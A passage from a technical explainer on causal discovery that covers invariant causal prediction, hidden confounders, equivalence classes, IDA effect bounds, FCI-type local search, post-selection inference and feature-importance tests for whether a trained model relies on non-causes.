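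The number of interventions needed depends on the graph. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear Gaussian model, one suitable intervention on each variable other than the target identifies all the parents. Sometimes a single intervention is enough. Suppose A and K are the parents of Y, A also causes K, and only K's equation differs between environments. Any set the method accepts must contain K, because otherwise the change in K reaches Y. But K is a collider between the environment and A, so conditioning on K makes A depend on the environment, and the set must also contain A. The method therefore returns both parents.

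### Why the output is often small

Even if the environments vary enough, a test with too few records will fail to reject many sets that are not invariant, and each such set can remove parents from the intersection. Patel simulated data with 1,000 variables, four of them parents, and first reduced the candidates to ten. With a sample size of 500, the test accepted on average 25 of the 210 sets of four variables and 0.8 of the ten single variables, and the intersection was empty. With a sample size of 2,000, it accepted four sets of four and no single variables, and the intersection contained 41% of the parents and no other variables.

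Patel also tried returning the smallest set that passed. With a sample size of 2,000, this rule found 53% of the parents but added an average of 0.62 false ones per run. A single wrong set can determine the result under this rule, while under the intersection rule it can only remove variables. These figures come from just eight simulated models.

The choice of test matters too. Zhang and colleagues show that comparing residuals from one pooled regression can miss a change even with unlimited data. Their example fits X1, Y and X4 in the worked example. Let X1 have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and let the noise in X4 have variance 4 and then 1. The coefficient of Y on X4 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X4} is clearly not invariant. If both environments have equally many records, the pooled coefficient is 0.5, and the residual is

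Y − X4/2 = X1/2 + (noise in Y) − (noise in X4)/2.

Its variance is 1/4 + 1 + 4/4 = 2.25 in the first environment and 4/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 2.25 in the second. The test therefore accepts {X4} as well as {X1}, and the output is empty. Comparing the coefficients from separate regressions would reveal the difference.

A test that rejects too often is more harmful, because the guarantee depends on how rarely it rejects the true parents. Patel measured how often this happened for several tests with an intended error rate of 5%. One that grouped records by their predicted value falsely rejected the parents in 49% of runs with linear equations, and the covariance test of Shah and Peters did so in every run. The best design still had error rates of 6% to 9%. The covariance test predicts the environment from the variables in the set, and strong interventions make that prediction almost certain, leaving little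 variation to test. Large differences between environments help rule out wrong sets, but they also make the tests less reliable.

### The cost of the search

The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables and reaches about a trillion at 40. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case unless P = NP. They study the problem of deciding whether any set of variables has the same best linear predictor in two environments, apart from the trivial predictor that ignores all inputs. They assume that the analyst knows all variances and covariances exactly.

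The proof translates 3SAT, a known hard problem, into this one. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three terms joined by "or". Gu and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into two covariance matrices and two lists of covariances with the target, so that a non-trivial invariant set exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore also solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

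The problem remains hard even when the environments vary enough to identify the answer and invariance means that the whole distribution stays the same, as Peters and colleagues require. By contrast, finding the best linear predictor for a single environment is easy. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and the problem may be easier on the graphs researchers meet in practice.

To test fewer sets, Peters and colleagues suggest limiting their size or first selecting a short list of variables by ordinary regression. If the short list contains all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the final guarantee falls to 1 − 2α. The search can also stop as soon as the empty set passes, since the output must then be empty.

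Further assumptions can make the problem easier. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) assumes that the target's equation is a logical conjunction, a list of conditions that must all be true, and finds the parents in polynomial time. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) first looks for a large invariant set that includes all the parents, then removes variables one at a time. Among the variables whose removal leaves the set invariant, it drops the one whose removal raises the prediction error least. The proof that this procedure keeps the parents assumes that the environments affect every parent.

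Gu and colleagues propose a compromise between accuracy and invariance. They minimize the average squared error plus a penalty on each variable's coefficient. The penalty is larger if including that variable makes the best predictor vary more between environments. With no penalty, this gives the most accurate predictor for the pooled data. As the penalty grows, the solution moves continuously towards one that uses only causes. Under additional conditions, it reaches the true causal coefficients with a feasible amount of computation.

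Zhang and colleagues keep the original goal but ask one question per variable: how close to invariant is the best set that leaves this variable out? They score a set S by comparing every pair of environments e and f:

I(S) = Σ w(e,f) · [ ‖β(e,S) − β(f,S)‖² + ρ · (ν(e,S) − ν(f,S))² ].

Here β(e,S) contains the coefficients from regressing Y on S in environment e, ν(e,S) is the error variance of that regression, w(e,f) weights each pair of environments, and ρ sets the importance of the second term. The score is zero if the coefficients and the error variance are the same in every environment. If the lowest score among sets without variable k is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set contains k, so k must be a parent. With p variables, this takes p tests, each at level α/p, and for large samples the chance of naming any false parent is again at most α.

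Finding the lowest score is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Here each variable gets a 1 if it is in the set and a 0 if not. The solver first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the score. If the limit for a group of sets is above the best score found so far, the solver can discard the group without checking each set. The search can still take exponential time. In simulations with ten candidate variables, the procedure found more of the parents than the original method did.

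### Interventions on the target

If an environment changes the equation for the target Y, the true parents are no longer invariant. The environment then acts as a direct cause of Y, so conditioning on other variables cannot make Y independent of the environment unless effects happen to cancel. With enough data, the test rejects every set and the method returns nothing.

Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy if such interventions are rare. An analyst who believes that the target's equation changed in at most two of ten environments can accept a set if it passes in at least one group of eight. There are 45 such groups, so each set needs up to 45 tests. The guarantee still holds, but wrong sets also have up to 45 chances to pass, which makes the output smaller.

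### Unobserved parents

When a parent is missing from the data, the consequences depend on its place in the graph. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish hidden mediators from hidden common causes in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*. They assume that the environments do not intervene on the hidden variables.

Borriero and colleagues prove that when a hidden mediator H lies between an observed variable X and the target Y (X → H → Y), X takes the place of H as a parent. They also prove that the target is invariant given this enlarged set of observed parents. This agrees with the definition of a parent as relative to the variables in the study. A hidden parent that is independent of the observed parents causes no trouble either, because its effect becomes part of the noise.

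A hidden common cause of the target and one of its parents is more serious. Suppose that H affects both X1 and Y:

X1 := H + V
Y := X1 + H + N

H, V and N are independent and have variance 1, except that V has variance 3 in the second environment. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second, although the causal effect is 1 in both. {X1} therefore fails the test, even though X1 is a parent.

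The difference Y − X1 equals H + N, which is not independent of X1 but still has the same distribution in both environments. Borriero and colleagues call this weak invariance. In this example, weak invariance is enough to find the effect, because the variance of Y − b·X1 is the same in both environments only if b = 1. Ordinary regression does not give this value, so an analyst has to search for it. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds for such a search, but the time needed to try a grid of values for every coefficient grows exponentially with the number of variables.

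Borriero and colleagues use instrumental variables instead. An instrumental variable affects a parent, is independent of the hidden common cause, and affects the target only through that parent. In a simulation with two targets, eight observed variables and five hidden ones, their method with instruments found the right parents in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for the version that ignored hidden common causes. The method chooses the passing set with the best average score on the Bayesian information criterion, so it does not have the guarantee that the intersection has.

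Borriero and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of 11 molecules in cells, with two proteins, P38 and Erk, as joint targets. Without allowing for hidden common causes, the method selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as the parents. When they removed Jnk from the data, PKC and Akt alone failed the test, but passed once four other molecules served as instruments. The result depends on those four being valid instruments, and they were chosen partly from an existing graph of the system.

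When a hidden common cause is present, the original method usually returns nothing, but it can return an indirect cause. Suppose B causes X1, X1 causes Y, a hidden variable affects both X1 and Y, and the environments differ only in B. The set {X1} fails because X1 is a collider between B and the hidden variable. The sets {B} and {B, X1} both pass, so the method returns B, which is an ancestor of Y but not a parent. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, such errors include only ancestors of Y, so with high probability the output contains no effects of Y.

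### Invariant risk minimization

All these methods need a list of variables that could be parents. An image classifier receives pixels, and no individual pixel is a plausible cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, therefore learns its own features from the inputs. It looks for the features that predict best among those for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment.

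That condition is hard to impose directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training objective. If Φ is the model's prediction and Rₑ its average error in environment e, training minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (the slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. A large λ therefore discourages features whose relationship with the target differs between environments.

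With squared error, the condition concerns only the best predictor, not its accuracy, so an effect of the target can meet it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Y has variance 2 and D := a·Y + noise. In the first environment, a is 1 and the noise variance is 2. In the second, a is 1/2 and the noise variance is 3/2. The regression of Y on D has a coefficient of 1/2 in both, so D meets the condition even though its equation has changed. The change appears only in the regression's error variance, which is 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second.

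Zhang and colleagues add that invariant risk minimization does not generally recover the parents, even in linear models, and that its results can depend on the training's starting point and settings. The method also has no counterpart to the 1 − α guarantee. Patel cites studies showing that the penalty does not always enforce the intended invariance, and that improvements over ordinary training often cannot be reproduced.

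## What can be concluded when several causal graphs fit the data?

When the data come from only one environment, or from environments that differ too little, several causal graphs often fit equally well. An analyst can still trust whatever these graphs have in common. In the worked example, X2, X3 and X4 are not parents of Y in any of the graphs, but X1 is a parent in some and not in others.

### The equivalence class

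Causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form an equivalence class. *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that two graphs are equivalent exactly if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents the whole class in one diagram. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every graph of the class, and is undirected otherwise. The PC algorithm's result for the worked example, X4 – X1 – Y → X2 ← X3, is a CPDAG. It represents the three graphs that fit the data: the true graph, which contains the fork X4 ← X1 → Y, and two graphs that instead contain a chain, either X4 → X1 → Y or Y → X1 → X4.

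X1 is a parent of Y in two of the three graphs, but that doesn't mean it has a two-thirds probability of being a parent, because the count depends on which other variables are in the dataset. Without X4, only two graphs would fit the data, and X1 would be a parent in one of them, although the evidence about X1 and Y would be the same.

### Definite and possible parents

A variable is a definite parent of the target Y if it is a parent in every graph of the class, a possible parent if it is a parent in only some of them, and a definite non-parent if it is a parent in none. In the CPDAG, a definite parent has an arrow into Y, a possible parent has an undirected edge to Y, and every other variable is a definite non-parent. This classification depends only on the edges at Y, so a local search such as MB-by-MB is enough.

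If A and B both have undirected edges to Y but no edge between them, they cannot both be parents of Y, because Y would then be a new collider. More generally, a group of possible parents can all be parents of Y only if every two of them share an edge.

Fang and colleagues ask a broader question, whether a variable X is a cause of Y at all, directly or indirectly. They answer it with a few independence tests and the edges around X:

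1. If X and Y are independent given X's definite parents, X is a definite non-cause.
2. Otherwise, add to the conditioning set all variables that have an undirected edge to X. If X and Y are still dependent, X is a definite cause.
3. Otherwise, look at the groups of these undirected neighbours in which every two share an edge, and take the groups that no further neighbour could join. If X and Y are independent given the definite parents and one such group, X is a possible cause. If they are dependent for every group, X is a definite cause.

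(When Y itself is in the conditioning set, X and Y count as independent.)

In the worked example, X4 has no definite parents, and its only undirected neighbour is X1. X4 correlates with Y but is independent of Y given X1, so it is definitely not a parent of Y but may be an indirect cause. This is correct, because X4 does cause Y indirectly.

A variable can also be a definite cause when all of its own edges are undirected. In an example that Fang and colleagues adapt from a network of respiratory diseases, smoking has undirected edges to lung cancer and bronchitis, and both diseases lead to shortness of breath. Lung cancer and bronchitis have no edge between them, so they cannot both cause smoking. Smoking must therefore cause at least one of them, so it causes shortness of breath in every graph.

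### Three verdicts on a model

The classification can now be applied to the predictor (X1 + X2 − X3)/2.

| Input | Weight | Graphs in which it is a parent of Y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | ½ | 2 of 3 | undecided |
| X2 | ½ | none | relies on a non-cause |
| X3 | −½ | none | relies on a non-cause |
| X4 | 0 | none | no reliance |

The verdict on X2 holds in all three graphs, because X2 is an effect of Y in each. Calling the model's reliance on X1 either causal or non-causal would be wrong in at least one graph, so the test must return "undecided". If the model also gave weight to X4, it would be relying on a variable that is not a parent of Y in any of the graphs but may be an indirect cause.

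Judging inputs one at a time can miss a conclusion that all the graphs support. Suppose a model relies on both A and B, and each is a parent in some of the graphs, but no graph has both as parents. Neither input can be ruled in or out on its own, but the model must rely on at least one non-parent, even though the test can't determine which.

### Computing an effect for every possible parent set

The same approach works for estimating the size of an effect. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) introduced the IDA method, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent", where a DAG is a directed acyclic graph.

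If the graph is known and the data are jointly Gaussian, the effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and X's parents. This coefficient is the change in Y when an intervention raises X by one. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero. IDA repeats this calculation for every set of variables that could be X's parents and reports all the results.

| Variable | Its possible parent sets | Effect on Y under each |
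|---|---|---|
| X1 | none; X4; Y | 1; 1; 0 |
| X2 | Y and X3 | 0 |
| X3 | none | 0 |
| X4 | none; X1 | 0.5; 0 |

So X1 raises Y by 1 or not at all. If all of a variable's possible effects were above zero, the analyst would know that it raises Y, even without knowing the graph. Maathuis and colleagues use the smallest absolute value among the possible effects as a lower bound on the size of the effect. They used these bounds to search for genes that influence how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces, so that biologists could test the genes with the largest bounds first.

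IDA calculates total effects, including those that pass through other variables, so a nonzero result does not show that a variable is a parent. Total effects can also rank variables differently from direct effects. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, with the variables renamed, Y := −A + 2B − C + noise, and raising B by one raises A and C by 0.8 each. B has the largest direct effect on Y, but its total effect is only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is smaller in size than the total effect of −1 from A or C.

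In a finite sample, IDA can return more values than there are possible effects, as *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) points out. In the worked example, the true coefficient of X1 is 1 whether Y is regressed on X1 alone or on X1 and X4, but the two estimates would differ slightly, and an analyst could mistake them for different effects.

*A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) describes reporting the minimum and maximum as bounds. For X1, this gives a range from 0 to 1, which includes values such as 0.5 that none of the graphs implies, so listing the separate values is more informative.

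### Hidden variables and selection

All of this assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones, and that selection has not distorted the data. Both assumptions can fail at once. In *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells that multiply in a laboratory before anyone measures their genes. Fast-growing cells come to dominate, and this selection makes two genes that both affect growth correlated. Hidden variables can be present too, such as unmeasured proteins that regulate several of the measured genes.

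Graphs that allow for hidden variables and selection need more kinds of edges. An arrowhead at a variable means that variable does not cause the one at the other end, and a circle means the data do not determine which mark belongs at that end.

| Edge | Meaning if there is no selection |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, though a hidden variable may also affect both |
| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, and a hidden common cause links them |
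| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, or a hidden variable may cause both |
| A o–o B | the data determine neither end |

If selection is possible, a plain end (a tail) at A on the edge between A and B means that A causes B or affects which records are in the data. An undirected edge A – B is then a sign of selection, whereas in a CPDAG it only means that the direction is unknown.

The best-known algorithm for finding such graphs is FCI (fast causal inference). Like PC, it removes edges by testing independences and then looks for colliders. But a collider only tells FCI where to put arrowheads, because a hidden common cause would put an arrowhead there too. Given correct test results, FCI finds every mark that is the same in all graphs of the class. In the worked example, it returns

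X4 o–o X1 o–o Y o→ X2 ←o X3.

FCI cannot establish that Y causes X2, since a hidden variable might cause both. But the arrowhead at X2 means that X2 does not cause Y, so a model that relies on X2 still relies on a non-cause. X1 remains undecided, with more possibilities than before. It could be a cause of Y, an effect of Y, or share a hidden cause with Y.

### Patterns that rule out a hidden common cause

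Some patterns of independence establish that one variable causes another and that no hidden variable affects both. Suppose that A and B are independent but become dependent given C, and that both are correlated with D but independent of it given C. Researchers call this pattern a Y-structure because its edges form a Y, with A and B pointing into C and C pointing to D.

If a hidden variable H caused both C and D, C would be a collider on the path A → C ← H → D. Conditioning on C would open this path and make A and D dependent. They are independent given C, so there is no such H. The same argument shows that D does not cause C. Since there is an edge between C and D, C must cause D. This also holds under selection, because an arrowhead at C also means that C does not affect selection.

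The worked example has half of this pattern, since Y and X3 both point into X2. If X2 had a measured effect, the edge from X2 to that effect would be certain. To establish X1 as a cause of Y in this way, the analyst would need two independent variables that point into X1 and are related to Y only through X1.

### A local search that allows for both

LoCaLS, a method by Li and colleagues, finds the direct causes and effects of one target while allowing for hidden variables and selection. It first finds the target's Markov blanket, runs an FCI-type search on those variables alone, and keeps only the results that are certain to agree with a search over all the variables. For example, it discards a collider between other members of the blanket, because the variable that separates them may lie outside the blanket. If some marks at the target remain undetermined, it repeats the search around nearby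 variables. Li and colleagues proved that, if all the tests are correct, LoCaLS determines the same marks at the target as FCI would.

In simulations with 200 variables, of which 5% were hidden and another 5% affected selection, LoCaLS ran fewer than 1,000 tests. Most of the other methods ran several thousand to tens of thousands.

Li and colleagues also applied LoCaLS to melanoma cells, with the immune gene B2M as the target. They learned the graph from unmodified cells and checked it against experiments in which researchers had perturbed individual genes. They counted a predicted cause as confirmed if perturbing it significantly changed the activity of its supposed effect.

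| Confirmed predictions by cell condition | LoCaLS | L-MARVEL (searches for the whole graph) | GraN-LCS (assumes no hidden variables or selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with immune cells | 91% | 54% | 33% |
| Treated with interferon | 70% | 52% | 33% |
| Control | 57% | 50% | 47% |

The advantage over L-MARVEL is large in two conditions and small in the third. The check cannot distinguish direct from indirect causes, and with thousands of cells even a slight change can be statistically significant, so passing it does not establish that the parent set is correct.

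In *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) speed up FCI and similar searches for the whole graph by repeatedly splitting the variables into smaller, overlapping groups. Their method allows for hidden variables but not for selection bias.

### Ambiguity that more data can and cannot remove

The three graphs in the worked example would fit equally well even with a million records, so whether X1 is a causal parent would remain undecided. Other uncertainties come from the sample and shrink as it grows. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse, because an error in a single test can produce a graph that looks unambiguous.

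Suppose X1 has only a weak effect on X4, with X4 := 0.1·X1 + noise. The correlation of X4 is then 0.10 with X1 and 0.07 with Y. In samples of 1,000 records, a test at the 5% level detects the dependence between X4 and X1 88% of the time, but misses the one between X4 and Y 40% of the time. If the test misses it, PC treats X4 and Y as unconditionally independent. If PC also keeps the edge between X4 and X1, it treats X1 as a collider and draws X4 → X1 ← Y. The analyst would then rule out X1 as a parent of Y, although it is the only real one. With 10,000 records, the test would almost never miss the dependence, and PC would correctly leave X1 undecided.

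This is a near-violation of faithfulness. The dependence exists, as faithfulness requires, but is too weak to detect in the sample. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, cites earlier proofs that no sample size is large enough for every distribution that satisfies faithfulness, because a dependence can always be weaker. A guarantee requires assuming a minimum strength for all dependences, which excludes a large share of the possible models.

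Zhao shows that a weak edge matters more in some parts of a graph than in others. In one example, X and Z both affect Y, and an edge joins X and Z, but the analyst doesn't know its direction. A variable W that affects X can reveal the direction, because W and Z are independent if Z causes X and dependent if X causes Z.

Suppose X directly raises Y by 1, Z raises Y by 0.5, and the effect between X and Z is also 0.5, with all noise variances equal to 1. The total effect of X on Y is 1 if Z causes X, and 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 if X causes Z. If W affects X with a strength of 0.5, and X causes Z, about 160 records are enough to detect the dependence between W and Z 80% of the time. If the strength is 0.05, this takes nearly 16,000 records, and until then the analyst cannot choose between 1 and 1.25. Zhao calls such a weak edge "malignant".

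A weak edge between X and Z is "benign" because the total effect hardly depends on its direction, which is also hard to determine. If the edge had a strength of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the total effect would be 1 under one direction and 1.025 under the other.

X and Z are the parents of Y whichever way the edge between X and Z points. We can therefore be certain whether a model relies on non-parents of Y, even when the size of an effect is uncertain.

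Choosing the best-fitting graph and then ignoring that the data were used to choose it is unsafe even if the weak edge is benign. For one version of this example, Zhao examined two rules that use a test to choose a graph and then report that graph's usual 95% confidence interval. In the worst case, the intervals contained the true effect at most 89% of the time under one rule and at most 73% under the other.

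### Rerunning the search to reveal an unstable graph

*Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (Chang, Guo and Malinsky, 2024) addresses this by running PC many times. In each run, every test statistic is replaced with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the observed value, with variance 1. Clear test results stay the same in nearly every run, but borderline ones change. For example, if the observed statistic for X4 and Y were 1.5, about a third of the draws would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96. Some runs would then have an arrow from Y to X1, and others would leave that edge undirected.

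Chang and colleagues discard runs whose arrows contradict each other, for instance by forming a cycle. For each remaining graph, they calculate a confidence interval for the effect under every possible parent set, as in IDA, and report the union of the intervals. In large samples, this union contains the true effect with at least the intended probability. The union accounts for the ambiguity within each equivalence class and the uncertainty about which class is correct.

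*Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (Kang, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reruns to measure uncertainty about the graph itself. It summarizes the collection of graphs both as a "ball" of all graphs within a certain distance of PC's original result and as a lower and an upper graph that enclose the whole collection. In large samples, the true graph has the intended probability of containing every edge of the lower graph and every collider that the lower and upper graphs share.

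Kang and colleagues also raised the threshold for rejecting independence, so that fewer runs contain edges produced by chance. They tested the method on 600 simulated datasets of ten variables each, with 1,000 reruns per dataset. PC's single result often differed from the true CPDAG. The confidence balls contained the true CPDAG much more often than PC recovered it, and the higher threshold made the balls considerably smaller with little loss of coverage.

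An analyst should conclude that a model "relies on a non-cause" only if the variable it uses is not a parent in any graph from any retained run. If the variable is a parent in even one graph, the verdict is "undecided". More records may help if the runs disagree, but if they agree on an undirected edge, the analyst needs a different kind of information.

### Background knowledge

Time order is often enough to tell which of two connected variables is the parent. Chang and colleagues modify the PC algorithm so that it always directs an edge from the earlier variable to the later one and never conditions on a variable that comes after both of those it is testing. If an edge joins X1 and Y, and X1 came first, then X1 is a definite parent of Y.

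Knowledge about other variables can be just as useful. If X4 came before X1, the edge between them becomes X4 → X1. X1 must then cause Y, because Y → X1 would make X1 a new collider. If X1 came before X4, the fork X4 ← X1 → Y and the chain Y → X1 → X4 both remain possible, so whether X1 causes Y is still undecided.

In *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge*, Zheng, Liu and He (2024) distinguish three kinds of knowledge about two variables: that one directly causes the other, that one causes the other directly or indirectly, and that one does not cause the other either directly or indirectly. Their local method uses this knowledge during the search. Adding it afterwards can leave some edges without a direction, because the orientation rules may need edges that a local search has not learned.

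Zheng and colleagues apply their method to fairness, where some approaches exclude every variable that a sensitive attribute influences. When the attribute may or may not influence a variable, background knowledge can show whether to exclude it.

When the data fit both directions of an edge, they cannot be used to correct a false belief about its direction. The same is true of edges proposed by a language model. Dates in a database can suggest the wrong direction, since a doctor may record a symptom before diagnosing the disease that caused it.

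### Choosing an experiment

An intervention can distinguish between graphs that fit the same observational data, but some interventions are more informative than others. The table shows what would happen in each graph of the worked example if an experimenter raised one variable. It omits X2, which rises with Y in all three graphs.

| Variable raised | Fork (true graph) | Chain from X4 | Chain from Y |
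|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Y and X4 rise | only Y rises | only X4 rises |
| X4 | no change | X1 and Y rise | no change |
| Y | no change | no change | X1 and X4 rise |

Raising X1 has a different result in each graph, so this one experiment is enough to identify the correct graph. It needs very few records. If the experimenter sets X1 to 0 in ten cases and to 2 in another ten, the expected difference in Y is 2, with a standard error of 0.45. The result would hold even if a hidden variable affected both X1 and Y, because setting X1 from outside removes the hidden variable's influence on X1. A second environment that shifts only X1 can serve the same purpose.

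Raising X4 would be a poor choice here, because it would rule out neither the fork nor the chain from Y. Raising Y would show that X1 is a parent, but not whether X1 causes X4.

The position of a variable in the graph determines how much an experiment on it reveals. Suppose that undirected edges join 1,000 variables in a single line. A graph without new colliders must have one starting point from which all the arrows lead away, so there are 1,000 possible graphs. Intervening on the middle variable shows which side the starting point is on, and repeating this on the remaining variables finds it in at most nine experiments. Testing the variables in order from one end could take hundreds.

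If we only need the parents of Y and there are no hidden common causes, a single intervention on Y is enough. The neighbours that respond are effects, and the rest are parents. But intervening on Y is often impossible, for example if Y is a disease. The experimenter then has to intervene on the possible parents one at a time. If no two of them share an edge, she can stop as soon as she finds a parent, since the others must be effects.

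## How is a trained model tested for reliance on non-causes?

An analyst who knows the target's parents can change a trained model's inputs and see which changes move its output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the candidate parents and the graph or graphs they come from. Doing this before looking at the model removes the temptation to accept as a cause whatever the model turns out to use.
2. Choose what counts as reliance. It can be a change in the model's output or a loss of accuracy, and it always refers to some range of input values.
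3. Change the inputs and run the model again. If the model cannot be run on altered inputs, compare its outputs across existing records while conditioning on the parents.
4. Compare the result with a threshold. If a model is deterministic, any change in its output proves reliance, so the threshold expresses how much reliance the user will tolerate.
5. Report the uncertainty about both the graph and the model. For the graph, this means repeating the comparison for every graph that fits the data and calling an input "undecided" if it is a parent in only some of them. For the model, it means resampling the test records. If the question concerns a training method, it also means testing several trained models, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can depend on different things.

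### Three measurements of reliance

The choice in the second step can change the verdict, as two models from the worked example show. The "X1 model" is the familiar predictor (X1 + X2 − X3)/2, with an error variance of 0.5. The "X4 model" is what a developer would get by training without X1:

0.2·X4 + 0.6·X2 − 0.6·X3, with error variance 0.6.

Here X4, a noisy copy of X1, takes the place of the only parent.

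The simplest measurement is how much the model's output changes when one input rises by 1 and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, this change is the input's weight. In other models, it varies between records, so analysts usually average its absolute value to keep increases and decreases from canceling out.

The other two measurements replace the values of an input and record how much the error rises. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write this as

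importance of Xⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is the loss (here the squared error), X₋ⱼ stands for the other inputs, and X̃ⱼ is the replacement for Xⱼ. Permutation importance shuffles the values of Xⱼ among the records, which breaks its link with the target and with every other input. Conditional importance given the parents draws X̃ⱼ from the distribution of Xⱼ given the parents, so only the link with the parents survives. When Xⱼ is itself a parent, the analyst conditions on the other parents.

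| Input | X1 model: output change | Permutation | Conditional | X4 model: output change | Permutation | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 1.92 |
| X3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, an input's permutation importance is 2β² times its variance, where β is its weight. X2 has a weight of ½ in the X1 model and a variance of 4, so its permutation importance is 2 × ¼ × 4 = 2. Its conditional importance is lower because X1 accounts for a quarter of X2's variance, and the replacement keeps that quarter.

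The most important disagreement is in the last row. The X4 model relies on X4, which is not a parent of Y, and shuffling X4 increases the error, but the conditional importance of X4 is zero. A new value of X4 drawn from its distribution given X1 copies X1 as well as the real value does, so the model predicts equally well with either. Conditional importance shows whether a model gains accuracy from information that the parents do not contain, so a value of zero does not show that the model ignores the input.

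Permutation importance does not show whether an input is related to the target. In the X1 model, X3 is independent of Y but has a permutation importance of 0.5, and X4 is correlated with Y but has a permutation importance of zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives general counterexamples of both kinds.

Another test is to remove an input and retrain. Removing X1 from the X1 model produces the X4 model and raises the error variance by only 0.1, even though the original model's output changes by half a unit for each unit change in X1. Retraining measures how easily other inputs can replace X1, which depends more on the data than on the model being tested.

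The output change is the measurement that matches the definition of reliance. It depends on the inputs' units, so comparing inputs requires a common scale. Changing X1 by one standard deviation moves the X1 model's output by 0.5, and changing X2 by one standard deviation moves it by 1. The two error-based measurements indicate how much of the accuracy comes from each input. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) provides a significance test for conditional importance. The test replaces inputs with "knockoffs", synthetic copies that keep the correlations with the other inputs but carry no further information about the target.

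### Inputs that never occur together

If all the inputs were independent, shuffling an input would be equivalent to drawing it from its conditional distribution. When inputs are correlated, shuffling produces records unlike any in the data. Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example in which two inputs are always equal, neither is related to the target, and the model outputs their difference. The output is always 0 on real records, but shuffling one of the inputs raises the error variance from 1 to 3.

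Something similar happened in their simulation, where a linear model trained on two nearly identical inputs, both unrelated to the target, included 0.36 times the difference between them. This term had little effect until shuffling made the inputs differ. The model relies on both inputs by the definition used here, but this matters only if they might differ more when the model is used.

Shuffling an input can create combinations of values that cannot occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also has gender as an input would test the model on pregnant men. A flexible model was not trained on such records, so its output for them depends on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, two of which were strongly correlated, and trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 records. Permutation importance ranked the two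 correlated inputs above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. With linear regression, the ranking was correct because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

Conditional replacement mostly avoids impossible records, but it has the opposite weakness. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it can greatly underestimate importance when inputs are highly correlated. If one input nearly determines another, the replacement value will be almost the same as the original, so the model has little change to respond to.

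Whether a test should keep or break the correlations in the data depends on where the model will be used. If new records will resemble the old ones, the analyst should keep the correlations. If the concern is a hospital where scanner and diagnosis are no longer linked, she should break that link in the test, using only combinations that could occur there.

### Testing the outputs for independence

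An analyst with a table of inputs and predictions can test one consequence of a model using only the parents, even if she cannot run the model. If the output is a function of the parents, knowing them determines it, so it is independent of all other inputs given the parents.

The X1 model fails this test, as it should. Its output equals X1 + (N + M)/2, where N and M are the noise terms in the equations for Y and X2. Given X1, the output has a partial correlation of 0.82 with X2. However, the test does not detect the model's use of X3. The model gives X3 a weight of −½, but the partial correlation is zero because X2 also contains X3 and the two contributions cancel. The test can also give a false positive. If a model used X1 and X2 but not X3, its output would still correlate with X3 given X1, because X3 affects X2.

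The test should cover all the inputs other than the parents jointly. A failure indicates that the model uses at least one of these inputs, but does not show which. It can also be a false alarm, as with any conditional independence test, if the parents are poorly measured or the test does not fully account for their effect on the output.

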